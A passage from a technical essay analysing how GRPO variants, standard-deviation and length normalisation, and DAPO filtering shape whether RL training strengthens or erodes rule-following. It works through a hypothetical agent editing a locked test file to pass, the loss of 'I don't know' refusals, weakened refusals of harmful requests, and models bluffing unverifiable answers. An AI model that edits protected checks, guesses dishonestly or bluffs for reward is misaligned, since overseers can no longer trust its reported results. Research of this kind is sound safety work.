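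### Six attempts that keep the lock and two that edit

Suppose all eight attempts reach the locked file in the same situation. Six respect the lock and two edit the file. Of the six that respect the lock, two pass the tests.

If both edits also pass, the group has four successes. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure −1. The lock-keeping attempts, with two successes and four failures, get a total credit of −2, and the edits get +2.

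If only one edit passes, the group has three successes. Each success gets +1.29 and each failure gets −0.77, so keeping the lock gets a total credit of −0.52 and editing gets +0.52.

The two totals are always equal and opposite because the advantages in a group add up to zero. The agent has one "keep" logit and one "edit" logit, so the "keep" logit changes by one eighth of the total credit for keeping, whatever the current probability of keeping the lock, given a learning rate of 1 and an average over the group. The change is −0.25 when both edits pass and −0.065 when one does.

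Without division by the standard deviation, the change is

(share that kept) × (share that edited) × (success rate of keepers − success rate of editors)

using the shares and success rates observed in the group. This is the REINFORCE formula p (1 − p) (Q(keep) − Q(edit)), with observed frequencies in place of true probabilities.

If all eight attempts keep the lock, the share that don't is zero, so the "keep" logit doesn't move, however many of them fail. REINFORCE with a fixed baseline would lower the logit whenever too few succeeded. GRPO cancels this penalty within the group, so it doesn't have to average out over many batches. All eight attempts keep the lock in 17% of groups if the agent keeps it 80% of the time, and in 92% of groups if the agent keeps it 99% of the time. The cancellation is exact only if the attempts reach the decision in the same situation. In a long task, the attempts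 may reach the file after different histories, and the penalty then cancels only to the extent that the network treats those situations alike.

Even when GRPO compares attempts within a group, it can penalize rule-following by chance. Suppose lock-keeping attempts and edits each have a 50% chance of success. Training on a group of six lock-keeping attempts and two edits will then weaken rule-following in 42% of cases, strengthen it in 42% and leave it unchanged in the rest. With only two edits, one lucky pass raises their observed success rate by 50 percentage points. Seeing one of two edits and two of six lock-keeping attempts pass is therefore very weak evidence that the rule is binding.

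### A single successful violation

Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for the update from one group with rewards of 1 and 0:

update = σ × (average eligibility of the successes − average eligibility of the failures)

where σ is the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. In the locked-file case, the bracket is the share of successes that kept the lock minus the share of failures that did. When both edits pass, half of the successes and all of the failures kept the lock, so the update is 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25, as before.

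Suppose seven attempts keep the lock and fail, and one edits the file and passes. Every failure kept the lock and the only success did not, so the bracket is −1, its lowest possible value. The standard deviation is 0.33, so the update is −0.33, a stronger push against the rule than in the group where both edits passed. Without division by the standard deviation, the bracket is multiplied by σ² instead of σ, and the update is −0.11, slightly weaker than the −0.125 for that group.

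So a group in which every attempt fails doesn't weaken rule-following at all, but replacing one of those failures with a successful violation produces an update about two-thirds as large as the maximum for a group of eight. That maximum is −0.5, reached when four attempts keep the lock and fail and the other four edit the file and pass. On a task that the agent can't do within the rule, most groups may have no effect, and then a single group may weaken rule-following considerably.

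### What the mean and the standard deviation change

Including an attempt in its own group's mean only rescales the update, as it did under REINFORCE. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows this for GRPO without the division. The locked-file agent's chance of success is 0.3 with the lock kept and 0.7 after an edit. Its expected update is −0.064 with the leave-one-out baseline and −0.056 with the plain mean of eight attempts.

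Dividing by the standard deviation also doesn't change the sign of the expected update at a single decision, as long as rewards are 1 and 0. For this agent, 63% of successes and 90% of failures come from attempts that kept the lock. The expected gap, successes minus failures, is −0.27 whether a mixed group contains one success or seven. The division changes only the positive factor that multiplies this gap, raising its average from 0.21 to 0.45. The expected update goes from −0.056 to −0.121, so the agent unlearns the rule about twice as fast.

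The division also cancels any change in the scale of the rewards. Under REINFORCE, scoring failures at −1 instead of 0 while leaving successes at 1 doubled the update. Under GRPO, the same change doubles both the numerator and the denominator of every advantage, so the advantages stay the same.

The division can matter more across several prompts because it changes how much each one counts. In large groups, it multiplies a prompt's update by 1/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the chance of success, so prompts that the agent nearly always fails or nearly always solves get extra weight. Liu and colleagues call this the question-level difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the update with the division, compared with 13.9% without it. At group size 8 the shift is smaller, from 14.3% to 17.0% in their simulation,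 because in many groups at the extremes every attempt gets the same reward.

That extra weight can decide whether a rule survives. Suppose the agent uses one logit for two tasks and keeps the lock 80% of the time in both. In the moderate task, keeping the lock succeeds with chance 0.55 and editing with chance 0.30. In the hard task, keeping the lock never succeeds and editing succeeds with chance 0.20. The expected updates for groups of 8 are:

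| | Moderate task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.035 | −0.028 | +0.0035 |
| With division | +0.074 | −0.080 | −0.003 |

Training slightly strengthens the rule without the division and slightly weakens it with the division, even though the tasks, rewards and agent are the same. The example was designed to be close to the point where the effect reverses, but the division gives more weight to hard tasks, where a rule is likely to constrain the agent.

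There is also a case for keeping the division. Lambert points out that removing it reduces the weight of problems that only a few attempts solve, and the model may learn the most from these. Bay and Yearick's simulation partly supports him. They trained 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single parameter, and the quarter that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division and 0.88 without. The simulation did not distinguish legitimate successes from ones that broke a rule.

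### More than two reward levels

With partial rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can reverse the sign of the expected credit, even at a single decision. Suppose that keeping the lock earns 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, while editing always earns partial credit of 0.2. Keeping the lock then earns more on average, 0.25 compared with 0.20. In a group with six lock-keeping attempts and two edits, the expected total credit for keeping the lock is +0.075 without the division and about −0.34 with it.

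The reversal comes mostly from the 18% of such groups in which all six lock-keeping attempts fail. The rewards are then six zeros and two scores of 0.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.087. Dividing by it turns a small difference in reward into a total credit of −3.46 for keeping the lock. Partial credit of 0.01 would have given the same figure. When some lock-keeping attempts succeed, the rewards vary more, so the division enlarges the advantage of keeping the lock much less. An action that reliably earns a little can therefore displace one that occasionally earns a lot, even when the second earns more on average.

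### Short refusals and long attempts

The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens. Liu and colleagues noticed that a failed response therefore gets the same total penalty whatever its length, so each token of a long one is penalized less. Among correct responses, the division favours short ones, since each of their tokens gets more credit.

A refusal is usually much shorter than an attempt. Suppose an agent's first command shows whether a server it needs is running. Half the time it is, and the agent succeeds and earns 1. Otherwise nothing will work, and the agent either refuses to go on after writing 20 tokens in total or keeps trying until it has written 2,000. Both earn 0. The group mean is 0.5 because the other half of the attempts succeeded.

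If we leave out the standard deviation, each token of the refusal gets −0.5/20 = −0.025, and each token of the long attempt gets −0.5/2,000 = −0.00025. The token where the agent commits to refusing or trying gets the same amount as the other tokens in its response, so the penalty for choosing to refuse is a hundred times the penalty for choosing to try. If the agent refuses half the time in this situation, the expected update on its "refuse" logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.025 + 0.00025), about −0.006. Training therefore moves the agent away from refusing, even though trying gets no reward.

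This effect comes entirely from the baseline, since neither choice earns any reward. The proof that baselines cancel requires the same baseline for every action, but dividing by length turns a baseline of 0.5 into 0.025 for the refusal and 0.00025 for the attempt. If the group mean stayed at 0.5, the scoring program would have to give refusals a reward of 0.495, nearly half that of a full success, before training stopped discouraging them.

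The effect appears when the agent's prospects at the decision are worse than the group's average. When they are better, both choices have positive advantages, and dividing by length favours the shorter one. If every attempt at the prompt fails, all the advantages are zero and length makes no difference. Following the rule also doesn't always produce a short response. An agent that keeps the lock and spends a long time looking for another solution gets a smaller penalty per token than one that edits the file and fails quickly.

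All of this is derived from the formula, while the published measurements concern the length of answers to mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on such problems. Under ordinary GRPO, its responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. After they removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, responses grew more slowly and wrong answers became substantially shorter. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside GRPO, where a form of supervised training that used both correct and incorrect responses led to longer outputs than one that used only correct responses.

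Liu and colleagues found the same bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. Each divided by response length, although the PPO formula doesn't call for it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

### Dr. GRPO, DAPO and leave-one-out

Liu and colleagues named their corrected method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It no longer divides by the standard deviation, and it divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each response's length. In the server example, the refusal and the attempt then get the same blame per token, and the expected update on refusing is zero. The method is equivalent to REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, except for a constant factor, so the earlier conclusions about binding and non-binding rules apply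 unchanged.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, keeps the standard deviation but divides by the total number of tokens in the group. This gives every token in a group equal weight, which removes the hundredfold difference between refusing and trying. A slight bias can remain, because a group with more refusals has fewer tokens, so each one counts for more.

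| Method | Divides by the standard deviation | Divisor for length | Groups where all attempts succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Each response's own length | No update |
| Dr. GRPO | No | A constant | No update |
| DAPO | Yes | Total tokens in the group | Discards and replaces them |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | No | None | No update |

According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries, including the widely used TRL and verl, have adopted DAPO's way of counting tokens. The strong bias against short refusals may therefore be less common in current training than the original GRPO formula suggests. However, Lambert warns that the balance between short and long responses can flip when a trainer adds up gradients from several small batches before updating the model.

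DAPO discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and keeps sampling other prompts until the batch is full. The discarded groups would not have changed the policy, so replacing them with mixed groups makes the average update larger. If half of all groups are mixed, the average update per step doubles. Its expected direction stays the same, so whether training was weakening or strengthening a rule, it now does so twice as fast. The filter was the last of several changes that DAPO added one at a time to ordinary GRPO. It raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, whereas the new length rule had added one point. Developers who care about capability have a good reason to use the filter, but they would have to check rule-following separately.

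DAPO also drops the KL penalty and raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 so that rare tokens can become common more easily. Both changes can let a rare violation spread faster if it earns reward.

### Filtering when the reward has other terms

Many developers add small terms to the outcome reward, for example to discourage long answers. The attempts in an all-fail group may then score differently, so GRPO no longer gives them all zero advantage. *EFRame* (2025) warns that the extra terms dominate the advantage in such groups, so training may reward a wrong answer merely for being shorter.

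The result depends on which number the filter reads. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with a reward of 1 or 0 minus a length penalty of at most 0.3. The model began with an accuracy of about 0.715. After 40 training steps, the average results over four runs were:

| Filter | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.080 |
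| Discards groups whose total rewards are all equal | 0.040 |
| Discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong | 0.754 |

Nearly all the all-fail groups passed the filter on total reward because their answers differed in length, and therefore in total reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarged those differences until they were as large as the differences between right and wrong answers, and the model learned to give short wrong answers. Its final responses were roughly 3 to 18 tokens long. The published version of DAPO avoids this problem by filtering on accuracy, but the software that Yu used also lets a developer filter on the total score. With that setting, the official DAPO training program ended at an accuracy of 0.160, compared with 0.763 when it filtered on accuracy.

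Dr. GRPO avoided the collapse with every filter setting, which suggests that division by the standard deviation was a main cause. Those tests were single runs, as were the ones with the official DAPO program. The collapse also depended on the kind of term. Rewarding longer wrong answers, or wrong answers in the correct format, did no visible harm within 40 steps.

Yu measured accuracy, and none of the tests involved a rule. But the mechanism applies to any added term, including one meant to protect a rule. Suppose the scoring program subtracts 0.05 for editing the locked file, and all eight attempts in a group fail, six that left the file alone and two that edited it. With division by the standard deviation, each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two gets −1.73. They would get the same advantages if the six had passed the tests and the two had failed. Without the division,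 the advantages are only +0.0125 and −0.0375.

A filter on accuracy, which Yu recommends, would discard this group. The penalty would then discourage edits only in groups with at least one success and one failure. The filter that stopped the collapse in Yu's experiments would therefore also remove a signal in favour of the rule. A filter that keeps a group if its attempts differ in either outcome or whether they broke the rule would preserve that signal and still ignore differences in length. Yu did not test such a filter.

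A length penalty could also mislead someone who monitors refusals. When every attempt in a group fails, the shortest response gets the highest score, and that response is often a refusal. Training would then make refusals more likely, and the log would record more of them, even though the reward has no term for following rules.

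## Refusals that disappear during mathematics training

In mathematics training, an instruction to say "I don't know" when the model can't solve a problem is a natural example of a binding rule, because the model gets no reward for following it, while a guess is sometimes right. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured what happens to these refusals. They used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer received a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both received 0.

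The models were tested on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 word problems from UMWP, 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware (one asks where all aliens are located), and 246 problems from SUM, a set made for the study by having another model alter competition problems, for example by deleting a necessary number. Before training, the four models' average refusal rates on such questions were between 0 and 0.2. Training lowered them further. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 0.30 to 0.08. Qwen2.5-7B, the version without instruction tuning, ended at 0.01 on all three sets. The models already guessed most of the time before training, so the refusal habit that training removed was weak to begin with.

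### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

On an answerable problem, refusing earns 0 and trying earns 1 with some probability q. By the formula for the locked-file agent, the expected update on the "refuse" logit is

p (1 − p) (0 − q)

where p is the probability of refusing. If the model refuses 30% of the time and solves 40% of the problems it tries, the update is 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.084. It is negative whenever the model has any chance of success and zero when it has none, so refusing can lose ground but never regain it.

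The ordinary training set contains only answerable problems, so training never directly discourages refusing unanswerable ones. The decline in refusals must carry over from answerable problems through shared parameters, as it did when the locked-file agent used one logit for every locked file. This carryover is likely because an unanswerable problem with one number missing looks much like an answerable one.

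This explanation is an inference, because Song and colleagues measured refusal rates but not advantages. They attribute the drop in refusals to rewards that fail to discourage overconfident answers, and suggest that the training data may contain too few refusals.

Models can also lose refusals without any outcome reward. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, asked models about events after their training data ended. Instruction-tuned models refused 24.5% of these questions, models trained with GRPO refused 16.7%, and models trained only to imitate a stronger reasoning model refused 8.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO, because one of the GRPO models, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, started from an imitation-trained model. That earlier training may account for its low refusal rate.

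### Adding problems that have no answer

The best evidence for the reward explanation is that changing the rewards brought most of the refusals back. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate after ordinary training, then the rate after training that included the unanswerable problems.

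| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.01 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.00 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.01 |

The three larger models now refused far more often than before any training. They also refused factual questions, although all the added problems were mathematical.

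The loss in accuracy was usually small. Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.90 to 0.88 on the school problems of GSM8K and stayed at 0.70 on the harder MATH-500. On AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems, it fell from 0.55 to 0.47, a difference of about three problems in Song and colleagues' average over eight runs. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned worse or refused problems it could have solved. Some unnecessary refusals would be unsurprising, since a manual check of 300 altered problems found about 13% to be faulty, and a faulty one may still have an answer.

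A simple calculation suggests that the larger models learned to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. Suppose a model has a single "refuse" logit for all problems and solves 40% of the answerable ones it tries. If a share u of the problems are unanswerable, refusing gives an average reward of u and trying gives 0.4 × (1 − u), so training favours refusing only if u is above 29%. With 10% of problems unanswerable, such a model would stop refusing altogether, but the larger models refused most unanswerable problems and still solved nearly as many answerable ones as before.

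The 1.5-billion-parameter model's refusal rate barely recovered when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and its accuracy on AMC23 still fell from 0.57 to 0.47. With 30%, its average refusal rate jumped to about 0.9, while its average accuracy on answerable problems stayed near 0.49, so it was not refusing everything. This model could also learn to tell the two kinds of problem apart, but it needed more unanswerable examples. At 10%, its refusals may have become too rare for training to reinforce before it learned when to use them.

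### Paying for refusals and charging for unnecessary ones

In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) used a more detailed reward. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and the model earned another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. On an answerable question, "I don't know" was penalized by 1. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a round of supervised training, then with GRPO on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable questions. They also tried smaller penalties and a version without unanswerable questions.

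| Model | Refuses unanswerable questions | Refuses answerable questions | Answers answerable questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Full method, no penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Full method, penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| Full method, penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

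When training included no unanswerable questions, the model nearly stopped refusing, as in the earlier study. However, this run doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome reward as well, because the penalty directly discouraged refusals.

That version also had the highest accuracy, 67.5% compared with 57.2% for the full method. Most of the gap seems to come from refusals rather than weaker reasoning. When the full model answered, it was right 71.9% of the time, compared with about 68% for the other version. The full model would close the gap if it answered the questions it refused and got half of them right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the other version, even though it almost never refuses questions it can't answer.

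The penalty changes how sure the model must be before refusing pays. Among questions that the model can't tell apart, let u be the share that have no answer, q the chance of solving one that does, and c the penalty for refusing it. If a refusal on an unanswerable question earns the full 1, refusing pays when

u / (1 − u) > q + c

With q = 0.5 and no penalty, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when more than a third of such questions are unanswerable. With a penalty of 1, that share must exceed 60%. The fall in unnecessary refusals from 36.2% to 20.4% fits this. The formula doesn't explain the slight rise in correct refusals between penalties of 0.5 and 1, which may just be variation between runs.

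### When refusing becomes too attractive

All these methods require the developer to know which training questions have no answer. A simpler option is to give every refusal a small reward, whatever the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent was trained with GRPO, either directly from the instruction-tuned model or after supervised training on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0.

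| Reward for refusing | From scratch: refused | From scratch: correct | After supervised start: refused | After supervised start: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.10 | 99.9% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.20 | 92.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.80 | not tested | not tested | 44.1% | 42.6% |

A refusal reward of 0.05 reversed the result of the mathematics experiments. With this reward, refusing earns more on average than trying on any question where the chance of a correct answer is below 0.05. Early in training from scratch, that can be nearly every question, because the agent hasn't yet learned to search. The same agent could learn to answer about half the questions when refusing earned nothing, so the small reward stopped it from learning something it could otherwise have learned. After the supervised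 start, the agent already succeeded often enough that trying was still worthwhile on most questions.

Zhang and colleagues didn't report how often the untrained agent succeeded, so "nearly everywhere" is an inference. They also removed questions that the model failed in every trial run, which makes very low chances of success less common. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges this small reward, as it did with partial credit for editing the locked file. In groups of 16 with two refusals and 14 attempts, refusing gets positive expected credit until the chance of a correct answer reaches about 15%, three times the refusal reward. This calculation leaves out the agent's separate citation scores.

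Once the agent refuses every time, this reward produces no more updates and the agent has no successes to learn from, so the collapse tends to persist.

Adding unanswerable questions, the remedy from the mathematics study, gave inconsistent results here. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. With the same mixture, the agent that began with supervised training refused only 1.8%. The supervised examples were all successful searches, and an agent trained on them alone never refused in the tests, so GRPO may have had too few refusals to reinforce.

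Zhang and colleagues' own method sets the refusal reward separately for each question. It uses an agent trained without refusals to estimate the chance of success p, with a minimum of 0.05. The starting reward is 1 − p^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. At their preferred γ of 0.2, refusing earns 0.45 on the hardest questions and 0.13 on questions where the agent succeeds half the time. If refusals across a batch become more common than expected, the method lowers the reward, to as low as −1. The agent trained from scratch with this method refused 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly. The agent given the supervised start refused 19.2%, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

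### Refusing harmful requests

During mathematics training, a model has many chances to say "I don't know" and earn less reward than it would by guessing. But it normally receives no harmful requests, so training doesn't sample refusals of them or compare those refusals with compliance. Training could therefore weaken these refusals only through shared parameters, and that link is less direct because a request for hate speech doesn't resemble an algebra problem.

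Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that outcome-based training on mathematics or code did not make Qwen models more likely, on average, to give harmful responses. They gave the models 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets before and after training, and used a second model to judge whether each response was harmful. The share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, whereas supervised training on worked reasoning raised it by about 25 points.

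The average hides a difference between models. Combining the five sets in proportion to their size gives these shares:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Outcome-based, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Outcome-based, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Outcome-based, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
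| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome-based, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Outcome-based, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Outcome-based, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to most of the prompts before training and so had few refusals to lose. The share of harmful responses rose in all four other outcome-based comparisons. Most of these increases are small enough to be noise, but the 32-billion-parameter model's four-point rise is less likely to be. It comes almost entirely from BeaverTails, the largest set, where harmful responses rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. Outcome-based training still did far less damage than supervised training from the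 same starting model.

Cho and colleagues also prove that safety stays constant under a KL penalty if, for each prompt, the safety of a response is statistically independent of its success. This resembles the earlier result that outcome rewards don't push against a non-binding rule. But the proof treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out shared parameters, which are the only way mathematics training could affect responses to harmful requests. The KL penalty is also unlikely to explain the mild results, because its strength in their training runs was at most 0.001, and even 0.05 was too weak to preserve the rule in the locked-file example.

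Kini and colleagues report a less favourable result on a related behaviour. They gave models text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations, along with a system prompt prohibiting toxic content. The average toxicity score was 13.5% for instruction-tuned models and 20.9% for GRPO-trained ones. However, the GRPO models refused 15.8% of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models, so they did not refuse less across the board. The paper's most striking safety figure, a fall from 80% to 20% in resistance to harmful prompts, comes from models trained by imitation, so it isn't evidence about outcome rewards.

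Reinforcement learning can weaken refusals of harmful requests more clearly when it targets refusals directly. *C-Instrument* (2026) describes a project that measured its progress with XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. After reinforcement learning, the model wrongly refused fewer safe requests on every test. The rate at which it failed to refuse harmful requests also rose, from 14.4% to 21.0% on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, and from 26.7% to 32.8% on the adversarial part of WildGuardTest. On XSTest, these failures rose only from five prompts to six, so a developer relying on that test would have seen almost no increase.

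## Honest attempts that fail, against false answers that always pay

In mathematics training, a model that guesses instead of saying "I don't know" may still be wrong. On some other tasks, the dishonest option can't fail because the scoring program can't check it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning teaches a model to take that option.

In one task, a model judges whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must add a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and a checker runs the program on that input. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so every "correct" answer receives a reward of b, whether it is true or false. A "buggy" answer receives r if its counterexample works and 0 if it doesn't.

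On a buggy program, a model that answers "correct" is bluffing and always earns b. A model that answers "buggy" is making an honest attempt, but it earns nothing unless its counterexample works, which happens with probability p. An honest attempt can therefore earn nothing even though the model told the truth about the program.

### The comparison within a group

Bottman and Oblomkov used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Suppose the model gives n answers to one buggy program and k of them are bluffs. Each bluff earns b, and each of the n − k honest attempts earns pr on average, so the expected group mean is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting it from each expected reward gives

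expected advantage of a bluff = ((n − k)/n) (b − pr)

expected advantage of an honest attempt = (k/n) (pr − b)

The numbers k and n change the size of these advantages but not their signs. In any group that contains both kinds of answer, training favours honesty on average if pr/b is above 1 and bluffing if it is below 1. This is the same rule as for the locked file, with pr in place of Q(keep) and b in place of Q(edit).

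One of the code models had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning, and b was 0.3. If r were also 0.3, an honest attempt would earn 0.22 on average. In a group of two bluffs and six honest attempts, each bluff would have an expected advantage of +0.06 and each attempt −0.02. Raising r to 0.51 increases the average for an attempt to 0.375 and the ratio pr/b to 1.25, which changes the expected advantages to −0.06 for each bluff and +0.02 for each attempt.

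Those are averages. Suppose r is 0.51 and four of the six counterexamples work, so that the group mean is 0.33:

| Answer | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buggy", counterexample works | 4 | 0.51 | +0.18 | +0.72 |
| "Buggy", counterexample fails | 2 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.66 |
| "Correct" (a bluff) | 2 | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Each failed attempt is penalised eleven times as heavily as a bluff, but the verdict "buggy" still gains 0.06 overall and becomes more likely. If only three counterexamples had worked, this honest verdict would have lost 0.07. With p at 0.735, three or fewer work in about 19% of such groups, and those groups reward bluffing even though the expected update favours honesty.

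### Chow's rule for abstention

The same comparison appears in older work on classifiers that may decline to answer. Chow derived the best trade-off between errors and declined answers in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates the result with a loss of 1 for an error and c for declining. The classifier should then decline when its most likely answer has a probability of at most 1 − c.

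For a language model, the usual version scores a correct answer 1, a wrong answer −λ and "I don't know" 0. Answering earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is positive when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 4, when it is more than 80% likely. Adding λ to all three scores leaves every advantage unchanged and makes the scores 1 + λ for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and λ for admitting ignorance. Chow's rule is then to answer when pr/b > 1, where p is the probability of being right, r = 1 + λ and b = λ. But here admitting ignorance earns the guaranteed reward, and answering is the risky action.

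With λ = 0, answering is worthwhile at any chance of success. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that many influential tests grade answers this way and so reward guessing. The same incentive removed refusals during mathematics training. Warning a model in the prompt about penalties doesn't seem to be enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that frontier models given explicit warnings typically abstained less than 1% of the time while answering more than 10% of questions wrongly, even when abstaining would have scored better. Adding the penalty to the training reward did work on logic puzzles, where models trained with higher penalties made fewer errors.

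### Two ways the threshold moves

The comparison of pr with b assumes p is fixed and covers only buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov correct it on both points.

The checker rewards only counterexamples that work, so training makes the model better at finding them and p rises. A ratio that starts at 0.95 can therefore rise above 1. But while the ratio is below 1, training also makes honest attempts rarer, which gives the model fewer chances to improve at them. Bottman and Oblomkov call this competition a race.

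The other correction comes from correct programs. On these, the answer "correct" gets a reward of b and "buggy" gets none, so training pushes the model towards "correct". Because the model uses the same parameters for all programs, some of that push carries over to buggy ones.

Let h be the model's probability of answering "buggy" on a given program. A group of n answers pushes this verdict up or down, on average, by

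(n − 1) h (1 − h) × (average reward for "buggy" − average reward for "correct")

The difference in reward is pr − b on a buggy program and −b on a correct one. To find the effect of a whole training step on a buggy program, Bottman and Oblomkov add up the pushes from all programs and multiply those from correct programs by a factor s, the coupling, which measures how much of the push carries over. The total is positive when W_t (p̃r − b) − s W_o b > 0. Dividing by W_t b gives their Proposition 1 for the code task: a small step makes the model more honest on buggy programs exactly when

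p̃ r / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s W_o / W_t

When the wrong verdict reduces the reward by a different amount c on the other kind of item, κ is s W_o c / (W_t b).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the Qwen code model |
|---|---|---|
| p̃ | Average chance that a counterexample works, with most weight on programs where the model still gives both verdicts | 0.67 |
| W_o / W_t | Sum of h(1 − h) over correct programs, divided by the same sum over buggy ones | 1.04 |
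| s | Effect of an update on a correct program, relative to one on another buggy program | 0.89 |
| κ | Pull from correct programs | 0.92 |

The honest verdict must receive enough reward to beat the bluff and also to offset the pull from programs where the other verdict is right. For this model, p̃r/b must exceed 1.92, which corresponds to a pr/b of about 2.1.

The coupling s measures an effect that the locked-file example assumed. An agent with one logit for all files has s = 1, and an agent that treats each situation separately has s = 0. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated s from the models' gradients before reinforcement learning and got values between 0.89 and 1.03, so these models behaved almost as if they had a single logit for all items.

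The pull fades during training. Once the model nearly always answers "correct" on correct programs, h(1 − h) is close to zero for those programs, and so is κ. A run with a ratio between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore become less honest at first, then recover if the model is still making honest attempts.

### The experiments

The code task used functions from MBPP, a collection of small Python problems. Half the functions contained one small change that made them fail a hidden test. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models on this task, a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters and Microsoft's slightly larger Phi-3.5-mini.

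Most of their runs used logic puzzles instead. Each puzzle lists facts and rules and asks whether a conclusion follows from them. The answer "derivable" earned b even without a valid proof, and "underivable" earned r only with a correct list of everything that does follow. A program can generate and check any number of these puzzles. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on an easier and a harder set, sometimes after a preliminary phase that raised its p. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems and could say "I don't know". The runs covered seven combinations of model and task.

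Each group had 8 answers, and most runs lasted 100 or 160 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how often the model gave the honest verdict on new items where a bluff was possible. They counted a run as surviving if that rate was 60% or more and as collapsed if it was 20% or less. For abstention, they measured how often the model still answered.

A control on the logic puzzles gave the honest verdict a reward of r at random, with probability equal to the starting p, whether or not the model's list was correct. The average reward started the same as in the checked run, but producing correct lists more often did not raise it. If runs just below the threshold recover because the model's skill rises, the control should collapse where the checked run recovers.

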